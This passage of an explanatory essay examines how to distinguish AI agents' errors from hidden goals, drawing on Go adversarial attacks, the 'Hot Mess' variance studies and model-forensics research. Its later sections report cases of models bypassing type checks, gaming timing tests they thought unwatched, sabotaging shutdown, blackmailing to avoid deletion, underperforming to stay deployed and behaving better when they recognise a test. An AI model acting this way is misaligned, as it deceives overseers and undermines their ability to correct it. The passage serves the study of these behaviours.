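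In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with a tablebase in every non-trivial position with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it worsened the result under perfect play, from a win to a draw or loss, or from a draw to a loss. A slow win was therefore as good as a quick one, just as a narrow win was as good as a large one for AlphaGo. They did not establish how often Leela might take so long to win that the game became a draw under the 50-move rule.

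The experiment used a strong version of Leela's neural network and a weak one from the start of its training. Each network played both by choosing a move immediately and by searching 400 continuations first. Adding up the results gives these totals.

| Version of Leela | Mistakes in 54,031 three-piece positions | Mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network, no search | 568 | 2,061,880 |
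| Weak network, with search | 13 | 171,936 |
| Strong network, no search | 5 | 47,581 |
| Strong network, with search | 0 | 714 |

The strong version of Leela with search made only about 35 mistakes per million four-piece positions. Each is certain to be a mistake, and a tablebase, unlike the consistency checks on Leela's ratings, shows which move was wrong and what Leela should have played.

In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws. Leela's network rated the drawing move highest, and searching 1,600 continuations did not change its choice. It found a winning move after about 12,000. Choosing the drawing move was an error in the full sense, because a better move existed and Leela could have found it by searching longer. In another position, the network's first choice was a winning pawn move, but short searches made Leela switch to another move, and it returned to the pawn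 move only after about 2,700 continuations. So an observer who sees an agent change its answer after more thought can't assume the second answer is better.

Observers can sometimes prove an error with more pieces on the board, because anyone, even a weaker player, can check a forced checkmate by going through the possible replies. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela did not find after examining 60 million positions. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a game against another chess program, Stockfish, in which Leela overlooked a forced checkmate in five moves. A conventional program, which checks possible moves more systematically, would usually find such a checkmate almost instantly.

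Exact answers exist outside games too, but mostly for small problems. If a delivery round has ten stops, a computer can check all 3,628,800 possible orders and prove that the routing agent's order was not the fastest. With 20 stops, there are about 2.4 quintillion orders. Even for ten stops, the proof shows only which order is fastest, so a dislike of left turns could still explain the agent's choice. Mistakes on small problems also don't show how often an agent errs on large ones, which matters in chess because a game starts with 32 pieces, far more than any tablebase covers.

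### Losing to a player that amateurs can beat

After AlphaGo lost the fourth game to Lee, its developers said they had come to Seoul because weaknesses were hard to find with internal evaluations alone, according to beSUCCESS. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, later trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, as Lee had in AlphaGo.

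KataGo had learned by playing itself. The attacking program, or adversary, learned by playing frozen copies of KataGo, and it trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules to beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players normally agree to remove stones that have no hope of survival, but under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still has enemy stones in it. The adversary left hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed without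 capturing them, and the adversary then passed too and won the count. Passing would have been sensible under ordinary human scoring, since KataGo would have won, and it was an error only because KataGo's developer had trained it for the computer rules.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

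The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by exploiting a particular blind spot, which people can also learn to exploit. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

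In Yudkowsky's terms, KataGo may be efficient relative to an ordinary player watching a normal game, but not relative to a person who knows the ring trick, because that person can predict its mistake many moves in advance.

Repeated defeats by such a weak player show that KataGo makes errors, even if nobody can say which move lost the game. A program that lost on purpose would have the same record, but it would presumably not predict a win. KataGo's internal estimates typically gave it more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

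Developers of other AI systems could also run an adversary against a frozen copy thousands of times, but they would need to define what counts as a loss. An adversary might find a traffic pattern that always sends a routing agent down slow roads. This is a loss only if the agent's goal is to minimize travel time.

### What happened when developers fixed the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began running 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a later version of KataGo that examined just 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

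Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the extra training on such positions that KataGo's developer had been running for more than a year. For the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, because KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo's network evaluated the safety of stones with a local rule that failed for large groups. They then trained new adversaries against each of the three resulting programs.

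| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on trap positions, to December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on trap positions, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
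| Different type of network | A ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained adversary that won 81% of games in the fourth row won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Learning to beat each known attack also took little computing. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. But the defended programs did not learn that large rings in general can be captured. Amateurs learn this easily, and humans find the new rings no harder to deal with than the old ones.

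### The goal in the rules and the goal in training

Since changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play training. KataGo's value network learns to predict who will win when KataGo plays itself. DeepMind likewise trained AlphaGo's value network on games that another of AlphaGo's networks played against itself. But the goal in Go is to beat whoever the opponent is.

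Suppose two copies of KataGo reach a position where a ring can be captured, and neither detects this. The copy that owns the ring will probably win, so a 99% estimate of its chance of winning could be accurate for that game, even though the same estimate would be badly wrong against the adversary. Leaving the ring open to capture is an error if KataGo's goal is to beat any opponent, but it may barely lower KataGo's chance of winning if the goal is to beat copies of itself.

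Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of training brought the two goals closer together, because KataGo played 18% of its games against an adversary while learning to defend. But those games could prepare it only for adversaries the researchers had already trained.

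## Third test: do repeated failures point the same way?

KataGo kept losing its rings in much the same way, which suggests a blind spot rather than bad luck. Language models can be checked for the same kind of pattern. They choose their words partly at random, so an observer can collect 30 separate attempts at the same task and compare the failures. An agent with a wrong goal should keep failing in the same way, because the same act serves that goal every time. Blunders are less likely to be so consistent. The depot will suspect a preference if the routing agent takes the 40-minute road on all 30 runs, and a poor search if it takes a different slow road each time.

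### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose an agent should output the number *t*. Call its output on one run *x* and its average output over many runs *m*. Then

E[(*x* − *t*)²] = (*m* − *t*)² + E[(*x* − *m*)²].

The left side is the agent's error. The first term on the right is its squared bias, which measures how far its average lies from the target. The second is its variance, which measures how much its runs differ from one another.

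Two hypothetical agents should both output 0. One outputs 4, 4, 5 and 3. Its average is 4, so its squared bias is 16. Its variance is only 0.5, which is 3% of its total squared error of 16.5. The other agent outputs −6, 6, −2 and 2. Its average is 0, so it has no bias, and its variance of 20 is all of its error. The first agent behaves as if it were aiming at 4, and the second as if it were aiming at 0 but missing in both directions.

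Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For a set of questions, they add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. The result does not measure how large the errors are. An agent that outputs −0.1 and 0.1 has an error-incoherence of 100%, just like the one that outputs −6 and 6.

### "The Hot Mess of AI"

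The name comes from a blog post by one of the team, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who argued that people who fear a superintelligence relentlessly pursuing the wrong goal assume it would be "supercoherent". Humans are the smartest creatures, and they often undermine themselves. In a small survey, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second. This is weak evidence because it records only impressions. In the 2026 study, the team aimed to measure the behaviour of AI models directly.

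Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models. All of these models reason in writing before they answer. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about a model's attitudes, such as how it would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. They also let the leading models give a probability for each option, so that uncertainty would not force a random choice.

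For every model and task, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. However, when the researchers raised the amount of reasoning a model was allowed, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore result from whatever makes the errors inconsistent, rather than cause the inconsistency itself.

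Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small neural networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers took this to mean that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

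Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worried about goals that developers instil by accident, so they recommended more research on badly specified rewards. If training penalises left turns and the routing agent learns this perfectly, it will have no variance, but its bias relative to what the depot wanted will never go away.

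### The dispute over the conclusion

The software developer's intuition that flaky failures are harmless does not easily apply to AI agents, and critics soon disputed the inference that scattered errors are accidents. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that a powerful model could have almost no error, nearly all of it variance, and still pursue goals contrary to human interests. RobertM also argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the "Hot Mess" paper's experiments.

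Sohl-Dickstein answered that errors that were mostly variance would still be good news, because copies of a model that strayed from its training goal would not all pursue the same wrong goal, or pursue it for long. He said that the conclusion about model size depended on how one weighed the experiments, but that the effect of task length was "extremely robust". He apologised for the blog post, parts of which he called sloppy, and the team revised it. A co-author agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" where the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

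*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) challenges the interpretation of the length result. It points out that a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the available answers than a short one can. Answers reached by long reasoning would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The correlation between reasoning length and variation still holds, but it is weaker evidence about how AI models fail.

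A rising share of variance also doesn't mean that wrong goals are becoming less common or less harmful. Suppose a wrong goal contributes a squared bias of 1 to an agent's error on both easy and hard tasks, while blunders contribute a variance of 1 on easy tasks and 9 on hard ones. Error-incoherence rises from 50% on easy tasks to 90% on hard ones, although the wrong goal does the same damage on both.

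### Steady failures without a hidden goal

Agents can also fail consistently because they believe something false. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions about mortgage applications. Each question had two versions, with different documents but the same correct answer. When Gemini 3.1 Pro got one version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the other wrong as when it got the first one right. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 6.8. Some of this must be because some questions are harder than others. But when the researchers read Gemini's reasoning, they found mistaken assumptions that would cause the same error repeatedly, such as that every wire transfer is international.

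Vision tasks give a cleaner example, because it is hard to imagine a motive for the errors. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow paths in an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs on the same image both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, whereas independent guesses would rarely match. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures on maths problems clustered on a few numbers and persisted when the model tried again. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an irrelevant passage in an economics exam could lead a model to give the same wrong answer from run to run.

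Bias can even come from the observer's mistakes. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) looked at 61 cases in which an agent did nearly the same thing every time it attempted a hard task. The automatic grader marked 52 of them wrong, but in about 30% of those the agent had answered correctly in words the grader didn't recognise.

Kinne (2026) argues in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that, besides failing in scattered ways or coherently pursuing a wrong goal, a model can drift away from reality while staying consistent and passing the usual checks. The routing agent with the false belief about left turns would likewise be consistent, taking the 40-minute road on all 30 runs.

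### Hidden goals that produce scattered failures

An agent can pursue the same goal in different ways, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent's results are consistent from run to run separately from whether its actions are. If the routing agent wanted to make the deliveries late, it could send the van down a different slow road each day. An observer would see no pattern in the roads but would see a steady delay in the arrival times.

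Sometimes even the results will scatter. The agent that outputs −6, 6, −2 and 2 may be trying to hit 0 and missing, or it could want to stay away from 0 while keeping its average there so that nobody notices. In a game such as rock-paper-scissors, a player who never varied would be easy to beat, so the best strategy is random. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that this measure would count such play as incoherent however good it was.

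David Johnston, another commenter, defended the study's basic idea, arguing that a capable agent with a wrong goal should know which act serves that goal best and keep choosing it, except where randomising works at least as well. An agent that picked a new goal at random each day would undo its own work and achieve little. This is a good reason to expect some consistency from a capable agent with a stable goal. But the exception covers the cases that matter most to an observer, because an agent with something to hide benefits from being hard to predict.

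Hidden goals that rarely show themselves pose a further problem, which the formula for the coding tasks makes easy to see. Hägele and colleagues scored each automatic check on the model's code as 1 if the code passed and 0 if it failed. If the code passes a check in a fraction *p* of the runs, then

squared bias = (1 − *p*)², variance = *p*(1 − *p*), error = 1 − *p*.

For a single check, dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*, so error-incoherence is the pass rate. Suppose a model sabotages the code in 3 runs out of 30 and passes the check in the other 27. By this formula, 90% of the error is variance, even though all three failures served the same goal.

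RobertM raised a related worry about a model that conceals its goal during testing. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would appear as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers did not want. That is true once the model acts on its goal, but while it is still behaving well to avoid detection, its only visible failures will be ordinary mistakes, which may well point in different directions.

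### Whose target?

An observer can calculate an agent's variance without knowing what the agent wants, but not its bias, which is the distance from a target the observer has chosen. The agent that outputs 4, 4, 5 and 3 has an error-incoherence of 3% if its target is 0. If its target is 4, the same outputs have no bias and an error-incoherence of 100%.

The joint hypothesis problem arises here too. If the routing agent takes the 40-minute road on all 30 runs, a depot that counts only minutes will find an error that is pure bias, while a depot that also counts left turns the way the agent does will find no error. A large, steady bias therefore shows that the agent doesn't reliably achieve the observer's goal, but not whether it is pursuing a different one.

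Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with agreed answers partly for this reason. When they removed the answer options from questions about a model's attitudes, they had no target for measuring bias, so they reported only how much the answers varied. They acknowledge in their blog post that needing a clear target limits what the method can reveal about hidden objectives, where an observer would most like to use it.

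### Later tests on stronger models

Variation between runs may not be error. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that a coherent agent can give different answers because the question is ambiguous or because it doesn't care which answer it gives. They cite an experiment that forced models to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers later added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. AlphaGo was similarly indifferent between moves that all seemed certain to win.

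Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Anthropic's Fable, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

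The researchers also reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend. Their experiment is not a replication of that study, because it counts only contradictions, not harmless variation, and none of its questions requires a long series of actions. They designed it to flag only glaring cases and do not claim that it proves the leading models are coherent.

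On longer tasks, results still vary a lot between attempts. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent built on GLM-5.1 attempted 32 tasks five times each. It passed 15 tasks in all five attempts, failed just one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers deliberately picked a middling model that would be erratic, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

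In Graham and colleagues' most surprising result, models deliberately trained to misbehave contradicted themselves much more than ordinary ones did. If a wrong goal produces consistent failures, these models should have been consistent. One of them, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked 20 times who it was. Another, trained on details from Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?". Two of the least consistent models had also become worse at school mathematics, so general damage from the training may explain part of the result. In a small trial on other models, mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency. The misbehaving models may never have had a stable wrong goal, in which case they cannot show how consistently an agent with such a goal would fail.

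## Fourth test: what happens when one circumstance is changed?

Thirty runs on the same map can show the depot how reliably the routing agent takes the 40-minute road, but not what the choice depends on. To learn that, the depot has to change something. Each explanation of the trip implies that some changes will affect the agent's choice and others won't, so the depot can write down what each one predicts, make one change and see what the agent does.

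### Writing down the predictions

Suppose the depot still has four explanations of the 40-minute trip to choose from. They predict the following.

| Change | Search stopped early | Dislikes left turns | Thinks left turns are slow | Longer road suits later stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the left turns from the shorter road | Stays | Switches | Switches | Stays |
| Allow much more time to search | Switches | Stays | Stays | Stays |
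| Give the agent correct times for left turns | Stays | Stays | Switches | Stays |
| Cancel the next six stops | Stays | Stays | Stays | Switches |

In the third row, the agent's information changes instead of the roads. This separates a dislike of left turns from a false belief about them, which no change to the roads could do.

Real predictions are seldom this certain. After the original trip, the depot assigned 60% to an error in the search, 30% to a hidden goal and 10% to its own misjudgement. Suppose it thinks an agent with the hidden goal has a 90% chance of switching roads when the left turns disappear. Under each of the other two explanations, it puts the chance of a switch at 10%, since any new map might disturb the search. If the agent switches, this one test makes the hidden goal the leading explanation, at 79%, and lowers the search error to 18% and the depot's misjudgement to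 3%.

The depot should write the predictions down first because it is easy to explain a result afterwards. If the agent had stayed on the longer road, someone convinced that it disliked left turns could have said it was following an old habit. The calculation also assumes that the agent's goal is the same on both maps.

### Why a change tells more than a rate

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, argue that researchers who want to know why AI models misbehave should measure how the rate changes with the circumstances. Suppose a model resists being shut down in a scenario that researchers wrote to provoke resistance. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may have resisted only because of how the scenario was written. Language models are easy to manipulate, and an equally careful scenario might have got the same model to do almost anything.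 Researchers can help separate the two explanations by removing the threat to the model and leaving the rest of the scenario unchanged.

A low rate is just as ambiguous. If a newly trained model rarely interferes with its shutdown, it may care less about surviving, or it may have become reluctant to interfere with any process that people have set up. These explanations predict different behaviour when something other than a shutdown threatens the model. Researchers can test for self-preservation more directly by checking whether the model interferes more when interfering would save it.

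The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, built 11 simulated workplaces. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of these settings independently and collected more than 600,000 runs from 23 models. They called six features strategic because those features affect whether misbehaving would be worthwhile, including whether a human would review the action and whether it would work. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

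They then fitted the model

odds of misbehaviour = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂),

where *b* sets the starting level and each *c* is the contribution of one feature. A feature that adds 0.69 doubles the odds, which raises a 10% rate to 18% and a 50% rate to 67%. The researchers preferred odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%.

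Strategic and non-strategic features explained the misbehaviour about equally well. The non-strategic features included explicit instructions not to misbehave, which ought to matter to any model that follows instructions, so this result doesn't mean that half of the misbehaviour was senseless. More capable models did not respond more to strategic features overall, though there was some evidence that they responded more to conflicts between their goals and the humans' goals.

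### From written reasoning to experiments

Surveys like this describe tendencies across many settings, but an investigator looking into a particular incident wants to know why one model did one thing. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper by Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, sets out a procedure for this kind of model forensics. The investigator first reads the reasoning the model wrote before it acted and lists the motives that this reasoning suggests. The investigator then changes the prompt or the surroundings in ways that would affect the behaviour under some of those motives but not others. Nobody has an independent record of why the model acted, so the paper's standard of proof is that separate experiments should agree.

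For the first step, the reasoning only has to suggest ideas worth testing, so it can be useful even if it isn't reliable evidence of what the model believed. *Why do models task game*, a later investigation, gives an example. DeepSeek v4 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds. If it failed, it was supposed to undo its changes and leave the work marked as a draft. In one run, the model noted several times in its reasoning that the automatic checks no longer covered how the charts looked, and it twice rejected the idea of exploiting this. It then got the time down to 143 milliseconds by changing how the charts looked, and marked the work as ready.

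This happened in only two of 77 runs, but it suggested that the model cheated partly because it thought nobody would notice. The investigators then varied what the model believed about oversight, and its rate of cheating changed. A crude habit of cheating would not depend on those beliefs, so the investigators rejected it as a full explanation.

Investigators would also like to test their methods on a case with a known answer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an attempt to create one from a simulated payment of $500. One model is instructed to secretly send money to an account whose address differs by one letter from that of the user's friend. Another model repays the friend, and the researchers then edit its record so that the wrong address appears everywhere. Both records show a payment to the same wrong account, but a good investigation should incriminate the first model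 and clear the second.

### What counts as a mistake

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action a mistake if the AI system caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if the system knew it was going against what the user wanted and went ahead. The distinction affects what a company should do next. If a model deleted monitoring code because it was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval may be enough, but a model that deleted the code on purpose would probably find a way round the filter.

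This is a different question from whether the agent made an error, because an error is measured against the agent's own goal, while both of these terms depend on the user's wishes and what the agent knew about them. The routing agent could fall into any of four combinations.

| What the routing agent did | By its own goal | In model forensics |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted speed and overlooked the faster road | Error | Mistake |
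| Avoided left turns, unaware that the depot would object | No error | Mistake |
| Avoided left turns, knowing that the depot wanted speed | No error | Misalignment |
| Tried to avoid left turns, knowing that the depot wanted speed, and picked a road with more of them | Error | Misalignment |

The agent in the second row has a hidden goal and pursues it well, yet an investigation could clear it of misalignment because it did not know the depot's staff would mind. Elsewhere, the post describes mistakes as harm caused by a lack of capability, which does not fit this agent very well. If the staff heard only that the agent had made a "mistake", they might give it a faster computer, which would not stop it avoiding left turns.

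### The shortcut in the type-checking task

The investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows the procedure from start to finish. The model had to set up an automatic check on a software library and then commit a small file (save it to the project's permanent record). The check looks for type errors, such as code that adds a number to a word, and blocks the commit if it finds any. The library already contained a great many, so the model could either fix them all or break its instructions and bypass the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

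Its written reasoning suggested two possible explanations. Some passages described fixing the errors as a lot of work, which sounds like laziness. Others described its own approach as more proper than the one the user had asked for, which could mean that it had misunderstood the job.

If the model was avoiding effort, it should use workarounds less often when there is less to fix. When the investigators reduced the number of type errors, the workaround rate fell smoothly. That fits a model avoiding effort, but it would also fit one that tried to fix everything and gave up when it couldn't.

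If the model had sincerely thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said the same when asked what another agent ought to do in its position, but it never did. This makes it much less likely that the model misunderstood the task. Together with the remarks about work, the two results make a decent case that the model was avoiding effort, which in the terms used here means that the workaround served a hidden goal.

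It is harder to establish whether the model knew the developer would disapprove. The investigators reasoned that a model which knew it had done something wrong would try to hide it. They let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and only a broad review would catch the workaround. If the model knew it had done wrong, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after cheating than after fixing all the errors honestly, but the investigators found no such difference.

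*Model Incrimination* does not treat this as clearing the model of wrongdoing. The model might have recognised the choice as a test or found the question confusing. It might also have known that it was breaking the rules and been unwilling to cover it up, as people sometimes are. The paper concludes that the preference for less effort is real, but that confounds like these limit confidence in the rest.

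When a specific prediction comes true, as with the falling workaround rate, few rival explanations would have produced the same result. A failed prediction, as in the review-scope test, is weaker evidence because the experiment may be at fault rather than the theory. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises investigators to change their minds very little after a failed prediction unless they have good reason to think the experiment would have detected the motive. The review-scope test would be stronger evidence if the investigators had first shown that it caught a model known to be hiding something.

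### Several motives at once

The Kimi case had one main suspected cause, but in an earlier set of case studies, Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz found a model with several motives. They asked a later version, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the investors in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the review with something harmless, the rate fell to zero.

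Removing only the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%. Changes aimed at the legal risk and at the harm to investors each lowered it by roughly 10 points. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several of these at once. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once other motives had been removed. That drop is small, but it illustrates a problem with testing motives one at a time. If either of two motives is enough to produce an act, removing only one may change nothing, and an investigator could dismiss both.

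The recipient mattered too. The model gave the warning in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Someone concerned only about the surveillance would presumably be keen to tell the regulator. Singh and Kroiz inferred that the model was also responding to whether the reader had money at stake.

None of this was obvious from the model's own explanations, which included many motives at once. Removing the motive that appeared most often in them did not have the largest effect.

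### Shutdown and blackmail

The same kind of experiment has weakened two well-known demonstrations of apparent self-preservation. In the first demonstration, models solving maths problems were told that a shutdown was coming. Some disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda suspected that the models were unsure which instruction took priority, since they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the resistance disappeared when the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, whereas a model determined to survive should have kept resisting.

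That is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, but weaker evidence against a weak one. A clearer order also gives the model a stronger reason to comply, which could outweigh a mild preference for staying on. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) draw a similarly limited conclusion in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They accept that the models sabotaged the shutdown, but say the original experiments lacked controls to distinguish self-preservation from ambiguous instructions or an incentive to finish the task.

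In the second demonstration, models blackmailed people who were about to delete them. The prompt told the model to analyse its situation and what this implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that when Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the blackmail rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%, a drop in the odds by a factor of about 28. Macar and colleagues found separately that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had almost no effect on whether it blackmailed anyone.

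The instruction clearly had a large effect on the blackmail rate. However, 18% is still high, and the experiment does not explain the remaining blackmail. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in its original blackmail tests, but this does not establish the motive either. According to the research round-up *AI Safety at the Frontier*, training models on scenarios similar to the test can lower the measured rate without improving their behaviour in different scenarios.

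An agent's motive can also be less ambitious than its act suggests. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded that the OpenAI agents in an incident that July mainly seemed to want to find out how their evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

### What else did the change change?

A counterfactual test is less reliable when the experimenter changes more than one thing, as may have happened in an experiment in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. Kimi K2 Thinking was given sample problems and had to write a prompt that would make another model better at maths in general. It often put the answers to the samples straight into the prompt. When the researchers required it to write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They took this as a sign of poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating, since a reminder had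 been enough to correct it. But being asked also showed the model that somebody was watching for this particular trick, which might also make a deliberate cheat stop.

Another problem is that researchers often adjust a scenario before the experiment until the model misbehaves, because well-trained models rarely do. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this can spoil any later comparison. Suppose researchers try 50 versions of a threatening scenario, running each 20 times, and the true rate of misbehaviour is 2% in all of them. By luck, about three versions will show misbehaviour in at least two of the 20 runs, a rate of 10% or more. If the researchers pick one of those, remove the threat and run it again, they should expect the rate to fall to about 2% even if the threat made no difference.

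Repeating the original version would reveal that kind of luck, but not whether the scenario's exact wording happens to produce a high rate in a particular model. If it does, almost any edit might lower the rate. To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted their scenarios using random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They note that a well-known study of blackmail lists the adjustments its researchers made to elicit bad behaviour. If that scenario had been tuned with the deleted instruction in place, some of the fall from 86% to 18% could be an effect that almost any edit would have had.

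Investigators also disagree about what their changes show. *Why did my model do that* examined a test in which documents warned that a model might not be deployed if it scored too well at maths. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 sometimes underperformed on purpose, and the post attributed nearly all of this to confusion about what the user wanted. One commenter disagreed strongly about o3, citing more thorough experiments that had also tested whether the model was sensitive to the consequences.

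### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a routing agent whose map the depot has edited to study it, language models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Singh and Kroiz distinguish models that work out what a test is measuring, and can therefore adjust their behaviour, from models that only detect that their surroundings look artificial. In the investment-email case, the model mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. The model warned investors about equally often in those runs as in the rest.

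Excluding those runs helps only if a model that recognises a test says so in writing. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found signs of test recognition at rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model had never mentioned a test.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can also change the result. In a blackmail scenario described in the same round-up, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with suspecting a test. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of runs with blackmail rose from 0 of 180 to 13. Suppressing parts of a model's activity could have side effects, but the result suggests that the model had avoided blackmail partly because it knew it was in a test.

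The bias can go the other way. Google's Gemini models sometimes misbehave more when they suspect a test, because they reason that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. So an investigator who learns only that a model recognised the test can't tell whether it would behave better or worse outside the test.

### Incidents that nobody can replay

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* says a company should at least keep the full record of the model's messages and copies of its files, so that the incident can be reproduced. If the model was using live websites or other outside services, another language model may be able to imitate their replies. OpenAI has had some success with a related method, in which a new model writes the replies in past conversations with users. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 5.1% of these simulated conversations as looking like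 tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

Even a perfect copy may not reproduce a rare act. If a model does something once in 1,000 runs, an investigator needs about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it again, and many more to tell whether a change makes the act less common. Restarting from a point just before the act can help, but by then the model may already have made the decision that needs explaining.

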